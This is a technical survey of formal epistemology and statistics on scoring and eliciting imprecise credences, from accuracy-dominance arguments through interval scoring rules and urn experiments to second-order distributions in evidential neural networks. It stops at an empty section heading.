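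Joyce argues for immodesty on the grounds that a person who expects some other credence to be more accurate than their own has a reason not to rely on their own. Keeping it would be like believing something while admitting that one shouldn't. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that this is a problem, but point out that it doesn't arise if the person expects the other credence to be only equally accurate. They therefore propose mild immodesty, which requires only that rational people regard their own belief as one of the rational ones. They trace the stronger condition to de Finetti's experimenter, who needed the honest report to be uniquely best.

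Mild immodesty is easy to satisfy. A score that gave every belief a penalty of 7 would do so, since every belief would look as good as every other. To rule out such scores, they add three conditions:

- A belief is more accurate than another if every credence in it is closer to the truth than every credence in the other.
- Adding credences that are all further from the truth never makes a belief more accurate. (They call this Savage's omelet law, because adding bad eggs cannot improve an omelette.)
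- Adding credences that are all closer to the truth never makes it less accurate.

They then prove that any continuous score of this kind gives an imprecise belief the same penalty as some single number between its lowest and highest values. For example, if the score uses the midpoint, [0, 1] always gets the same penalty as 0.5.

This does not trouble them, because they think the case for imprecision was never about accuracy. Alison, a historian, knows that the US president Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers. Bill believes it too, but only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president had them. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but Alison has better evidence for hers. In the same way, a precise and an imprecise credence could be equally accurate, while only the imprecise one fits the evidence.

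Berger and Das reply that precise and imprecise credences are not always tied on accuracy, so the evidence cannot always serve as a mere tiebreaker. In their dice example, total ignorance is guaranteed to be less accurate than an equal credence in each side, and the evidence would have to outweigh that loss. A defender of imprecision can avoid this result by denying that overall accuracy depends only on the accuracy of each credence taken separately, but most accuracy-first philosophers accept that claim for precise credences.

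### Can accuracy require or permit imprecision?

In Schoenfield's example of a coin of unknown bias, a credence of 0.5 is never less accurate than the interval [0.05, 0.95], so people who care only about accuracy have no reason to prefer the interval. She concludes that if rationality requires the interval, it demands more than an interest in accuracy can justify. This is a serious problem for Joyce, who has written that rules of evidence matter only as means to accuracy.

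A defender of imprecision might say that imprecise credences are allowed but not required. Schoenfield replies that if 0.5 is never more accurate than [0.05, 0.95], then accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0.5 even when the coin is known to be fair. But nearly everyone accepts the Principal Principle, which says that people who know the chance of an event should match their credence to it. Philosophers who reject imprecise credences avoid this difficulty because they can use a score on which 0.5 dominates the interval.

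Berger and Das suggest that the Principal Principle could be saved by counting an imprecise belief as irrational if it contains any probability that would be irrational to adopt on its own. For a coin known to be fair, that rules out every set containing a number other than 0.5. They offer a similar rule to exclude sets that contain incoherent probabilities, but admit that it conflicts with the idea that a belief can't be required if another is always at least as accurate.

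Their own argument against merely permitting imprecise beliefs is that some coherent precise credences dominate certain imprecise beliefs, as with the dice. Accuracy-first philosophers usually say that dominated beliefs are irrational. A defender of imprecision could forbid only the dominated imprecise beliefs, but total ignorance might then be rational for a four-sided die and irrational for a five-sided one, even though the evidence is equally unspecific.

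### Carr measures distance from chances

Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, changes what counts as getting things right. She begins by noting that we ordinarily measure distance to the nearest point, so a café four blocks from the edge of Central Park is four blocks from the park. If we measured the accuracy of beliefs this way, an interval would be as accurate as its most accurate member, so everyone should adopt [0, 1].

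The result is different if accuracy means closeness to the objective chance instead of the truth value. Suppose an event had a chance of 0.3 and then happened. Avital had a credence of 0.3 in it and Ben was certain of it. Ben's credence was closer to the truth value, but in one sense Avital was right, because 0.3 was the chance.

Carr gives each belief two measures of inaccuracy, one for the member closest to the chance and one for the member furthest from it. Her rule is to discard any belief that another dominates on the closest-member measure, and then to discard any remaining belief that another survivor dominates on the furthest-member measure. In her example, a coin's chance of heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. With squared distances, three candidate beliefs compare as follows:

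| Belief | Closest member, if the chance is 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | Furthest member, if the chance is 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 / 0 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0 / 0.09 |
| [0.2, 0.8] | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.36 / 0.09 / 0.36 |
| [0, 1] | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.64 / 0.25 / 0.64 |

The closest-member measure eliminates 0.5, and the furthest-member measure then eliminates [0, 1]. That leaves [0.2, 0.8], which runs from the lowest to the highest chance the evidence allows, as Joyce's view requires. The order is essential because the furthest-member measure, if applied first, would eliminate both intervals in favor of 0.5.

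This proposal gives up extensionality, since accuracy no longer depends on truth values, and it replaces the single number with two. Carr agrees with Schoenfield that no single measure of inaccuracy can justify a requirement to be imprecise. But she compares this to renting a flat near a large campus. A tenant might care about the distance to the nearest building or to the furthest one, and both are facts about how close the flat is.

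The proposal also has some awkward consequences. If a fair coin has already landed out of sight, the chance of heads is now 0 or 1, so the rule seems to call for [0, 1], although 0.5 is surely right. Carr deals with this by adding a step that takes account of chances at different times. She has no such remedy when a witness who is 90 per cent reliable says that a coin of unknown bias landed heads. Tails remains possible, so the lower end of the interval stays at 0 and the testimony seems to make no difference. Carr replies that anyone who thinks credences should cover all the chances that the evidence leaves open faces this problem. She also concedes that other measures and decision rules, supported by equally plausible arguments, would favour precise credences. She doubts that imprecise credences are ever required, so her proposal is best read as showing what a defender of the requirement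 would have to accept.

### Konek fits the score to the belief

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, keeps continuous numerical scores and bases them on the gambles that a belief makes worth accepting. With an imprecise credence, a gamble is worth accepting if no probability in the set gives it a negative expected payoff. Once the outcome is known, the person may have accepted gambles that lose money and failed to accept gambles that make money. Konek's scores add up both kinds of error over all possible gambles.

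A simplified version uses a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, which people can buy or sell at any price between 0 and 1. Someone with the interval [0.4, 0.6] will buy at 0.4 or less and sell at 0.6 or more. If it rains, selling at 0.7 loses 0.3, and failing to buy at 0.5 misses a gain of 0.5. Averaged over all prices, the losses come to 0.08 and the missed gains to 0.18, for a total penalty of 0.26. The total is the same if it stays dry.

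A precise credence gets exactly its Brier penalty under this method, so 0.5 gets 0.25 and does better than the interval. Konek proves a general result of this kind, that the score is strictly proper for precise probabilities when both errors count in proportion to the money involved. An interval can do better only if losses count for more than missed gains:

| Weight on losses | 0.5 | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.25, 0.75] |
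|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.3125 |
| 1.5 | 0.3125 | 0.30 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.375 |

The weight needed to keep an interval from being dominated depends on its width. No other belief dominates [0.4, 0.6] when the weight is 1.5, but [0.25, 0.75] needs a weight of 3, so the rule has to be chosen to suit the set. Konek works with three outcomes and much more flexible penalties. He starts from a given set of probabilities and constructs a score to suit it. He calls the construction "lamentably baroque", but has proved that nothing dominates the chosen set under the resulting score. The further result that every incoherent belief is dominated depends on two conjectures.

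The bottom row of the table shows the drawback. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gets a penalty of 0.5 for the credence that matches the chance, and would be certain to get a lower one with [0.25, 0.75]. Builes and colleagues set aside Konek's earlier scores because those scores conflict with the Principal Principle in this way. Carr objected that under Konek's earlier proposal the right amount of imprecision depends on how much a person minds error and not on their evidence, and the same is true of the weights here.

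Konek accepts that his scores will lead some forecasters to report something other than what they believe, and thinks this can be useful. An expert who is too afraid of error may have an interval so wide that it helps no one, and a score could encourage a narrower one. Public health officials might instead want a score that encourages wider intervals. He also notes that engineers training a neural network to give imprecise probabilities need a score that changes smoothly, which rules out dictionary-style lists.

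### Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield count guesses

Builes and colleagues judge credences without a score, by the guesses those credences permit when a person has to choose between two propositions. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, you should guess that a fair coin will land heads rather than that it will rain. With the interval [0.3, 0.7], you are neither more nor less confident in rain than in heads, so you may guess either.

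This explains why it is irrational to move from 0.4 to [0.3, 0.7] without new evidence. The interval permits every guess that 0.4 does, plus some that look worse from your present point of view, such as guessing rain rather than heads. The same reasoning rules out Delia's first step. It also forbids replacing 0.5 with [0, 1] when you know that a coin is fair, so the approach is compatible with the Principal Principle.

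However, moving from [0.3, 0.7] to 0.4 is allowed. It only reduces the number of guesses you may make, and keeping the interval would not make you definitely more likely to answer any question correctly. On this approach, therefore, only precise credences are strictly immodest.

The authors admit that many people will find this hard to accept. Someone with no idea whether there is life on other planets could settle on a credence of 0.9 without learning anything. They consider a diner who knows that one of two restaurants is superb and the other terrible, while a third is reliably very good. Becoming confident for no reason that a particular one of the two is superb might lead the diner to take a foolish risk. They reply that the risky choice was already permitted before the diner became confident, if a choice is forbidden only when it is forbidden under every probability in the set. That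 makes the change harmless by the diner's own standards, but Joyce's requirement still fails, because anyone with an imprecise credence may immediately exchange it for a precise one.

### Rational belief and honest reporting

Much of this dispute concerns what people should believe and doesn't solve the scorer's problem. Even if Pettigrew and Leitgeb are right that nobody should have imprecise credences, some people may have them anyway, and the same theorems limit a scorer who wants to find out what they are. The arguments about whether accuracy can require or permit imprecision don't help the scorer either.

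Rationality may require only mild immodesty, but a scorer needs a stronger condition. A forecaster who regards [0, 1] and 0.5 as equally good has no reason to report one rather than the other, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves call midpoint scoring useless to an experimenter. Carr's measure depends on the chance of rain, which a scorer cannot observe, rather than on whether it rained. Scorers could use Konek's rules, but to make a particular interval the best report, they would have to know its width beforehand.

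Joyce's decision to stop using single numbers as scores is more promising for elicitation, because Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane did the same to get their strictly proper score. But forecasters given sets of penalties also need a way to rank them. Guesses can also reveal something about imprecise beliefs. If people have to guess either that it will rain or that a device with a known chance of lighting up will do so, those whose credence in rain is the interval [0.3, 0.7] must choose rain when the device's chance is below 0.3 and the device when it is above 0.7. Between those values they may choose either, so the point at which they switch need not be an end of the interval.

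## Can a set of probabilities be elicited by changing the terms of the exercise?

The impossibility theorem applies to an exercise in which the forecaster makes one report, and the report and the weather determine one numerical penalty. Statisticians have tried changing these terms by using two penalties and ranking one above the other, by keeping an ordinary proper score and asking for every forecast the person would accept, or by making part of the scoring random. To work, each procedure needs its own assumption about how a forecaster with a set of probabilities chooses between options. In the main example below, the forecaster's credence in rain is the interval [0.6, 0.8].

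### Two penalties in order of priority

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) score the two ends of the interval separately. The forecaster reports a lower number a and an upper number b, and receives a modified Brier penalty for each:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | (1 − a)² | 1 + a² |
| Upper penalty | 1 + (1 − b)² | b² |

The lower penalty has strict priority, so the upper penalty matters only between reports that do equally well on the lower one.

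Now suppose the forecaster uses Γ-maximin and judges each report by its worst expected penalty over the interval. For a probability p, the expected lower penalty is

1 + a² − 2pa.

This falls as p rises, so for any positive a the worst case is the lowest probability in the interval, 0.6. At that probability the expression equals (a − 0.6)² + 0.64, and the best lower report is 0.6. The expected upper penalty is

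b² + 2p(1 − b),

which rises with p for any b below 1. The worst case is now 0.8, where the expression equals (b − 0.8)² + 0.96, and the best upper report is 0.8. The forecaster therefore reports both ends honestly.

This works because of the extra penalties of 1. The lower penalty has an extra 1 in dry weather, so a pessimist filling in the lower number always worries that rain is as unlikely as the evidence allows. When filling in the upper number, the pessimist worries that rain is as likely as the evidence allows.

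As before, adding the two penalties together removes the incentive to report honestly. A Γ-maximin forecaster then judges each report by its total penalty at a single worst-case probability, instead of using a separate worst case for each end. For the honest report, that probability is 0.6 and the total is 1.52. Reporting 0.6 for both ends lowers the total to 1.48.

Making the upper penalty count for very little doesn't help. If the scorer divides it by 100 before adding, the honest report has a worst-case total of 0.6488, while giving 0.6 twice has one of 0.6484. At any fixed exchange rate between the two penalties, the forecaster does best to give some single number twice. The lower penalty must therefore have absolute priority, so that no reduction in the upper penalty can make up for even the slightest increase in the lower one. This is hard to arrange with money, since any two sums have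 an exchange rate.

The forecaster must also look for a new worst case at each step. Someone who instead looked for the one probability that made the pair of penalties worst, with the lower penalty taking priority, would settle on 0.6 and then report it as the upper end too.

Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the method also works for forecasters who first keep only the E-admissible options, those that are best under at least one probability in the set, and then apply Γ-maximin to them. For the lower penalty, the best report under each probability p is p itself, so the first step leaves the numbers from 0.6 to 0.8, and Γ-maximin selects 0.6. Forecasters who stop after the first step could report any number in that range as the lower end.

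### Asking for every acceptable forecast

Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper score but change the question. The examiner announces the score and asks the forecaster for all the single-number forecasts they would find acceptable, rather than just one. Which forecasts are acceptable depends on the decision rule. Besides E-admissibility and Γ-maximin, Schervish and colleagues consider maximality, under which a forecast is acceptable unless some single alternative is better according to every probability in the set.

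For someone with just one probability, all three amount to minimizing the expected penalty.

The results depend on the lemma that, under a strictly proper score, the expected penalty grows as a forecast x moves away from the believed probability p in either direction. This is obvious for the Brier score, because the expected penalty is (x − p)² plus a term the forecaster can't change.

For other scores, it follows from a theorem Schervish published in 1989. Apart from a constant, any proper score for a single event is a collection of small bets, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. The penalty for forecasting above t is t if it stays dry, and the penalty for forecasting below t is 1 − t if it rains. For someone with a credence of p, the expected penalty is (1 − p)t for forecasting above t and p(1 − t) for forecasting below it. The first minus the second is t − p, so it is better to forecast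 above thresholds lower than p and below thresholds higher than p.

Someone with a credence of 0.6 who reports 0.7 is on the wrong side of every threshold between 0.6 and 0.7. Reporting 0.8 puts them on the wrong side of those between 0.7 and 0.8 as well and corrects none of the earlier mistakes, so it must be worse. Scores differ in how much weight they give to each threshold. (The lemma doesn't say whether 0.5 or 0.7 is worse for this person, since those forecasts lie on opposite sides of 0.6.)

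Under any strictly proper score, the E-admissible forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set, because only the forecast that matches a given probability has the best expected score under that probability.

Under maximality, forecasts that fall in gaps in the set are also acceptable. Suppose the set contains only 0.6 and 0.8, perhaps because two experts disagree. The 0.6 expert expects any forecast above 0.7 to score worse than 0.7, and the 0.8 expert expects the same of any forecast below 0.7. No alternative is better according to both, so 0.7 is acceptable even though it is neither expert's probability. A forecast of 0.85 is not acceptable, because it is farther than 0.8 from both experts' probabilities and both therefore prefer 0.8. In general, maximality returns the closed convex hull of the set, which for a single event is the whole interval from its lowest point to its highest,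 including the ends.

| Belief | E-admissibility | Maximality | Γ-maximin with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Only 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Only 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

An examiner who recovers only the convex hull of a set of probabilities can miss a judgment that every member of the set shares. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, two experts agree that events A and B are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.8, so their probabilities for both events happening are 0.08 and 0.48. The convex hull includes the average of the two opinions, which gives 0.5 for each event and 0.28 for both together, rather than the 0.25 that independence would require. Under the averaged probabilities, B is evidence for A, which both experts deny.

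Γ-maximin loses much more information about the set. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. If a forecaster's interval includes 0.5, no other forecast guarantees a lower expected penalty, so a Γ-maximin forecaster reports 0.5. More generally, *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities* (Bailie and Derr, 2025) shows that a Γ-maximin forecaster gives the best answer for the probability in the set that makes the outcome hardest to predict. Under the Brier score, this is the probability closest to 0.5, because an honest forecaster with credence p expects a penalty of p(1 − p).

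The probability with the highest expected penalty for an honest report depends on the score. Schervish and his co-authors give a strictly proper score whose penalty for a report of x is 1 − 3x² + 2x³ if it rains and 2x³ if it stays dry. The two penalties are equal at about 0.577, so a forecaster with the interval [0.5, 0.7] reports 0.577 under this score and 0.5 under Brier's. This also explains the two ranked penalties. For an honest report, the expected lower penalty is 1 − p², which is greatest at the lowest probability in the interval, and the expected upper penalty is greatest at the highest.

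No score can get a Γ-maximin forecaster to state the width of their interval directly, because of a condition that Bailie and Derr prove. If an answer has the best worst case for each of two sets, it also has the best worst case for the two sets combined, because the combined worst case is the worse of the two. The intervals [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.8] both have width 0.2, so the answer "0.2" would have to be best for both. It would then also have to be best for the two intervals combined, but that set stretches from 0.2 to 0.8, a width of 0.6. The lowest point of a set meets this condition, since two sets with the same lowest point still have it when combined.

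Under E-admissibility with any strictly proper score, the forecasts a forecaster may submit are exactly the probabilities in their set, but the score applies to one forecast and the examiner wants the full list. If the forecaster later chooses which listed forecast to submit, a longer list can't do any harm, so they may as well list every number from 0 to 1. If the examiner instead draws a number at random from the list, listing [0.6, 0.8] raises the average Brier penalty by about 0.0033 compared with listing only 0.7, whether or not it rains. In either case the forecaster has no incentive to give an honest list.

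Watching what people choose doesn't solve this problem, because someone who finds everything from 0.6 to 0.8 acceptable could submit 0.7 every time.

### Drawing the weights at random

Singh and colleagues try to supply that incentive. They add a decision-maker who will act on the forecast and who needs some way of turning an interval into a single probability. For a single event the procedure is as follows:

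1. The decision-maker announces how a weight w between 0 and 1 will be drawn.
2. The forecaster reports an interval.
3. The decision-maker draws w and averages the two ends, giving weight w to the upper end and 1 − w to the lower one.
4. The decision-maker acts on that average, and the forecaster receives a fixed share of the resulting gain or loss, possibly with a fee.

Singh and his co-authors call this a randomized tailored score, because the forecaster's score is tailored to the decision the forecast will inform. If the decision-maker chooses a number and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome, the forecaster in effect gets a Brier penalty on the average.

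Suppose w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the forecaster reports a lower end of 0.6 + x and an upper end of 0.8 + y. The honest average would have been 0.6 + 0.2w, and the reported one differs from it by (1 − w)x + wy. If the forecaster also uses w to average their own probabilities, the extra expected penalty is the square of this difference. Over all values of w, it averages

(x² + xy + y²)/3.

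The part in brackets equals (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4, so it is zero only if x and y are both zero. The honest interval is therefore the single best report. Someone who reports 0.7 alone has x = 0.1 and y = −0.1 and expects to lose 0.01/3, or about 0.0033. With the $8 prize in the belief-elicitation experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, that loss would be less than three cents.

The weight has to be uncertain when the forecaster reports. If everyone knew that w would be one half, only the midpoint would matter, and 0.7 would score as well as [0.6, 0.8]. Singh and colleagues show this in a simulation where the forecaster's interval is [0.4, 0.6]. When the weight is known to be one half, a report of 0.5 scores as well as the honest interval, and so do some other intervals if the decision-maker uses the worst case. Only [0.4, 0.6] gets the best expected score when the weight is drawn uniformly.

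They prove that the method works in general if every possible weighting could be drawn. For a single event, a coin toss would be enough. If only the lower end counts on heads and only the upper end on tails, the extra expected penalty is (x² + y²)/2, which is again zero only for a truthful report.

The coin toss makes the assumption about the forecaster easier to see. On heads, the forecaster has to evaluate the report as though the probability of rain were 0.6, and on tails as though it were 0.8. But the coin has no effect on the weather. A forecaster who bears this in mind can work out the average penalty for each report if it rains and if it stays dry, and then compare the reports without using the announced weights. With the uniform draw, the figures are:

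| Report | Average penalty if it rains | Average penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty using the announced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.0933 | 0.4933 | 0.2067 |
| 0.7 alone | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |

The honest interval does worse on average in both kinds of weather, but it has the lower expected penalty in the last column only because that column is calculated with a high probability of rain when w is high and a low one when w is low. That calculation would suit someone with a precise credence of 0.7 in rain who also thought the draw carried information about the weather. Anyone who thinks the draw and the weather are unrelated will save about 0.0033 on average by reporting 0.7, and the forecaster in the proof expects to lose exactly that amount by doing so.

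Singh and colleagues' result is correct for the forecasters they define, who adopt the announced weights as their own. They defend this assumption by arguing that forecasters with a set of probabilities can't choose a report by themselves, so the decision-maker has to help them. But a forecaster may already have a decision rule, and even one without a rule can see that 0.7 gets a lower average penalty in both kinds of weather.

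The procedure also removes the indecision it was meant to elicit. Suppose that, under the ordinary Brier score, a forecaster must choose between reporting 0.65 and 0.75. If the probability is 0.6, the lower report has the smaller expected penalty by 0.02, and if it is 0.8, the higher report does by the same amount. A bonus of 0.001 for choosing 0.65 would not change this disagreement, which is why the forecaster counts as undecided and not merely indifferent. Under the random weights, reporting 0.65 alone and reporting 0.75 alone have the same expected penalty, so any bonus, however small, would decide between them. Adopting the weights gives the forecaster a complete ranking of all reports, as a single probability would, so the interval they report no longer leaves them undecided about anything.

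The method better fits another of Singh and colleagues' interpretations, in which the interval is the joint report of several forecasters who disagree. If one forecaster's credence is 0.6 and another's is 0.8, each can supply one end of the interval, and a coin toss can determine which one gets paid. Each then has the usual incentive to report honestly. But both have precise credences, so the method amounts to using the Brier score twice.

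### When the examiner doesn't know the decision rule

A report of 0.6 under the Brier score could come from someone with a credence of exactly 0.6, from someone with the interval [0.6, 0.8] who follows Γ-maximin, or from someone with the interval [0.3, 0.9] who picked one of many E-admissible forecasts.

One check is to use more than one score. People with a precise credence who minimize their expected penalty give the same number under every strictly proper score. Someone who gives 0.6 when facing only the lower penalty and 0.8 when facing only the upper one therefore either lacks a precise credence or isn't minimizing their expected penalty. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because people may be only partly pessimistic. Economists often model this by giving weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. A forecaster with the interval [0.6, 0.8] and an α of 0.75 would report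 0.65 under the lower penalty and 0.75 under the upper one, as would a complete pessimist with the interval [0.65, 0.75]. With an α of 0.5, the same forecaster would report 0.7 both times and appear to have a precise credence.

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, found a way to make α cancel out. They begin with a standard method, in which the experimenter varies the share of red balls in an urn until a person is indifferent between betting on red and betting on rain. If the person has a precise credence in rain, that share equals it. Otherwise the share mixes belief with attitude, as the reports above did. Asking about "no rain" as well is not enough to separate them, because it gives two equations with three unknowns, α and the two ends of the person's range of probabilities.

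Their solution uses urns whose contents are only partly known. An urn might hold 100 balls, of which at least 60 are red and at least 20 are blue, with no information about the other 20. The chance of drawing red is then between 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter looks for an urn that makes the person indifferent both between betting on rain and betting on red, and between betting against rain and betting on blue.

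Let r and s be the lowest and highest possible shares of red. For our forecaster, the two indifferences amount to

αr + (1 − α)s = 0.6α + 0.8(1 − α)

αs + (1 − α)r = 0.8α + 0.6(1 − α).

Adding the equations gives r + s = 1.4. Subtracting the first from the second gives (2α − 1)(s − r) = 0.2(2α − 1). Unless α is one half, the width s − r must be 0.2, so the experimenter can conclude that r is 0.6 and s is 0.8 without knowing the value of α.

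To find the right urn, the experimenters asked a series of questions and then showed each person a scale with two sliders, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue. Each slider position represented a choice between a bet on the event and a bet on an urn, and people could correct any choice before confirming it. At the end, a computer selected one choice to play for real. If the participant had chosen the urn, they counted out the required balls, and the rest came from an urn of unknown composition. A winning bet paid €20.

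The experiments involved 233 students. In one of them, 101 students considered bags of green and yellow chips and knew only the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from each bag. Abdellaoui and colleagues also had the students state intervals for some bags directly, without any payment that depended on the answer. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Share that were green | Width inferred from choices | Stated width |
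|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The intervals inferred from choices narrow sharply as the evidence grows, as they should if they reflect what people believe. The stated intervals hardly respond until there have been 100 draws, and not even then when half the chips are green. The paper considers the two methods similar enough in aggregate to support using stated intervals in large surveys. That seems reasonable when evidence is scarce, but less so when it is plentiful. The methods also don't agree closely about individuals. The correlation between a person's average interval widths under the two methods was only 0.23.

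Nearly everyone showed some imprecision on the choice-based measure, including 99 of the 101 students in the experiment with bags. In another experiment, 52 students who had taken two entrance exams considered the marks of other candidates. Of these students, 35 had wider intervals on average for the exam with the less predictable marking.

This is probably the best answer for an examiner who doesn't know how pessimistic a forecaster is, but it requires people to apply the same α to the weather as to an urn. It also recovers only the midpoint if α is one half. This could be a common problem, because anyone who assumes that half the unknown balls are red treats the urns as if α were one half. A person with a precise credence of 0.7 who made this assumption would find the urn with the interval [0.6, 0.8] as good a match as one with exactly 70 red balls.

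People must also treat each choice as though it were the only one. Someone who thinks about the random selection as a whole may notice that an equal chance of holding a bet on rain or a bet against it wins half the time, whatever the probability of rain. Mixing the two bets therefore removes the uncertainty that the experimenter wants to measure. Forecasters facing random weights could likewise average over the possible weights.

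Finally, the method requires people who can rank any two bets or judge them equally good. Someone who decides by E-admissibility or maximality may find no urn that is exactly as good as a bet on rain, only a range of urns that they can't rank against it. If the experimenter makes them choose anyway, their answers will still yield an interval, but its ends may depend on how they happened to make each choice.

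## Does asking for a distribution over probabilities avoid the problem?

Each procedure in the last section had to assume a rule for how a forecaster with a set of probabilities chooses between reports. A forecaster who could weight each probability in the set would not need such a rule. The weights would form a second-order probability, which is a distribution over the possible values of a probability. Someone who has never seen a particular coin might have a flat distribution over its chance of landing heads, while someone who has tossed it hundreds of times would have a narrow one. Many machine-learning researchers have adopted this idea because they want to know whether a network's forecast of 0.5 comes from knowledge or ignorance.

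The Beta distributions are a convenient family for coins. Beta(1, 1) is flat from 0 to 1. Beta(100, 100) is a narrow hump around 0.5, with about 95 per cent of its weight between 0.43 and 0.57.

A second-order probability differs from an imprecise credence. Wang and Chau (2026) explain in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* that a credal set specifies which distributions are admissible but gives them no probabilities. Suppose two networks put the probability of rain at 0.6 and 0.8. Weighting them equally implies a credence of 0.7 in rain, whereas a credal set containing 0.6 and 0.8 implies no single credence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two representations on 14 benchmarks in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, building both from the same network predictions so that only the representation differed. Joyce's objection to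 treating unknown chances as equally likely also applies to a flat second-order distribution.

### Why one toss cannot reward the difference

Suppose a report gets a penalty of H if the coin lands heads and T if it lands tails. If the chance of heads is θ, the expected penalty is θH + (1 − θ)T. The forecaster doesn't know θ and so averages this over their distribution. H and T do not vary with θ, so the result is

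mH + (1 − m)T,

where m is the mean of the distribution. Its width has dropped out.

A forecaster whose distribution is Beta(1, 1) and one whose distribution is Beta(100, 100) both have a mean of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected penalty for both. A report that is best for one is therefore best for the other. A strictly proper score would have to make each forecaster's own distribution their only best report, so no such score exists. The most a scorer can do is apply the Brier score to the mean of the reported distribution. An honest report is then one of the best, but it ties with every other distribution that has the same mean.

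Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) studied the problem for machine learning in general. They define the expected penalty of a report by drawing a probability from the learner's second-order belief, drawing an outcome with that probability, and averaging the penalty over both draws. As before, a proper score makes the honest report one of the best, and a strictly proper score makes it the only best one. Their theorem for classification states that a score cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions:

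- The penalty is almost continuous, and it is lower for an outcome exactly when the report's mean probability for that outcome is higher.
- Some report gets a lower penalty on an outcome than another report does, despite giving that outcome a lower mean probability. In addition, its penalties on the other outcomes exceed its penalty on this one by no more, in total, than the other report's do.

With only two outcomes, the second condition means that one report dominates another, and nobody would choose the dominated report. The first condition leads to a result that is slightly too strong, because the Brier score of the mean meets that condition and is proper, although not strictly. But the calculation with H and T rules out strict propriety for every score, including any that meet neither condition, and the paper's conclusion is about strict propriety.

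### Evidential networks

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each label. An evidential network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels. In the usual method, described in *probly* (2026), engineers train the network to minimize a squared error plus a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. They measure the network's ignorance by its "vacuity", the number of labels divided by the sum of the parameters, which is 1 for Beta(1, 1) and 0.01 for Beta(100, 100).

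The squared error is averaged over the distribution that the network outputs. For a coin, this average equals the Brier penalty for the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance. Without the charge, the best output would therefore have no variance, which would represent certainty about the coin's chance of heads. The charge favors more variance, and its size determines how much the best output has.

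Suppose the penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the coin lands heads half the time, the best Beta distribution is about Beta(2.5, 2.5) when λ is 0.1 and about Beta(25, 25) when λ is 0.01. These distributions are the same whether or not anyone knows that the coin is fair. The width penalty in the earlier interval score had the same defect, since forecasters scored best by reporting a number that the scorer had chosen. In *probly*, the final coefficient is 1 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another.

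Some researchers accept this criticism and still use the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) applies it to data on users' clicks, but concedes that we should not expect minimizing the loss to give the distribution the right shape. It treats the spread as a useful rough guide. To keep the distribution from collapsing to a point, it adds a reward for spread and stops training early.

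### What a second toss reveals

Bengs and colleagues suggest that a meaningful score would have to compare the report with observed probabilities, which nobody can observe. Several outcomes from the same source can partly take their place. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of θ² over the forecaster's distribution, and this does depend on the width:

| Belief about the chance of heads | One head | Two heads | Four heads |
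|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.5 | 0.251 | 0.064 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Either 0.21 or 0.79, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.194 |

Someone with the flat belief would raise their credence in heads to 2/3 after seeing one head, so their probability for two heads is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. For someone with the Beta(100, 100) belief, the first head makes almost no difference, so their probability for two heads is about 0.251. A scorer can ask for the probability of two heads and score the answer with the Brier score. A forecaster with the flat belief who answered 0.251 would expect a score about 0.0067 worse than if they answered 1/3. The honest answer minus the square of the mean is the variance of the belief, which is 1/12 for the flat belief and about 0.0012 for the narrow one.

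Forecasts of two tosses don't reveal the whole distribution. The last two beliefs in the table have the same mean and variance, and their forecasts don't differ until the fourth toss. In general, forecasts of n tosses reveal the first n moments, which are the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. The incentive to report the finer details is also weak. If the scorer applies the Brier score to the number of heads in four tosses, adding the squared errors for the five possible counts, a forecaster who holds one of these two beliefs but reports the other loses only about 0.002.

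The method requires the chance to stay the same from toss to toss, and the tosses to be independent once the chance is fixed. It also works only for forecasters who have weights to report. Someone whose credence in heads is the interval [0.05, 0.95], with no weights, also has an interval for two heads, from 0.0025 to 0.9025. Schoenfield's argument applies to that interval as it did to the original one.

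### Training on repeated labels

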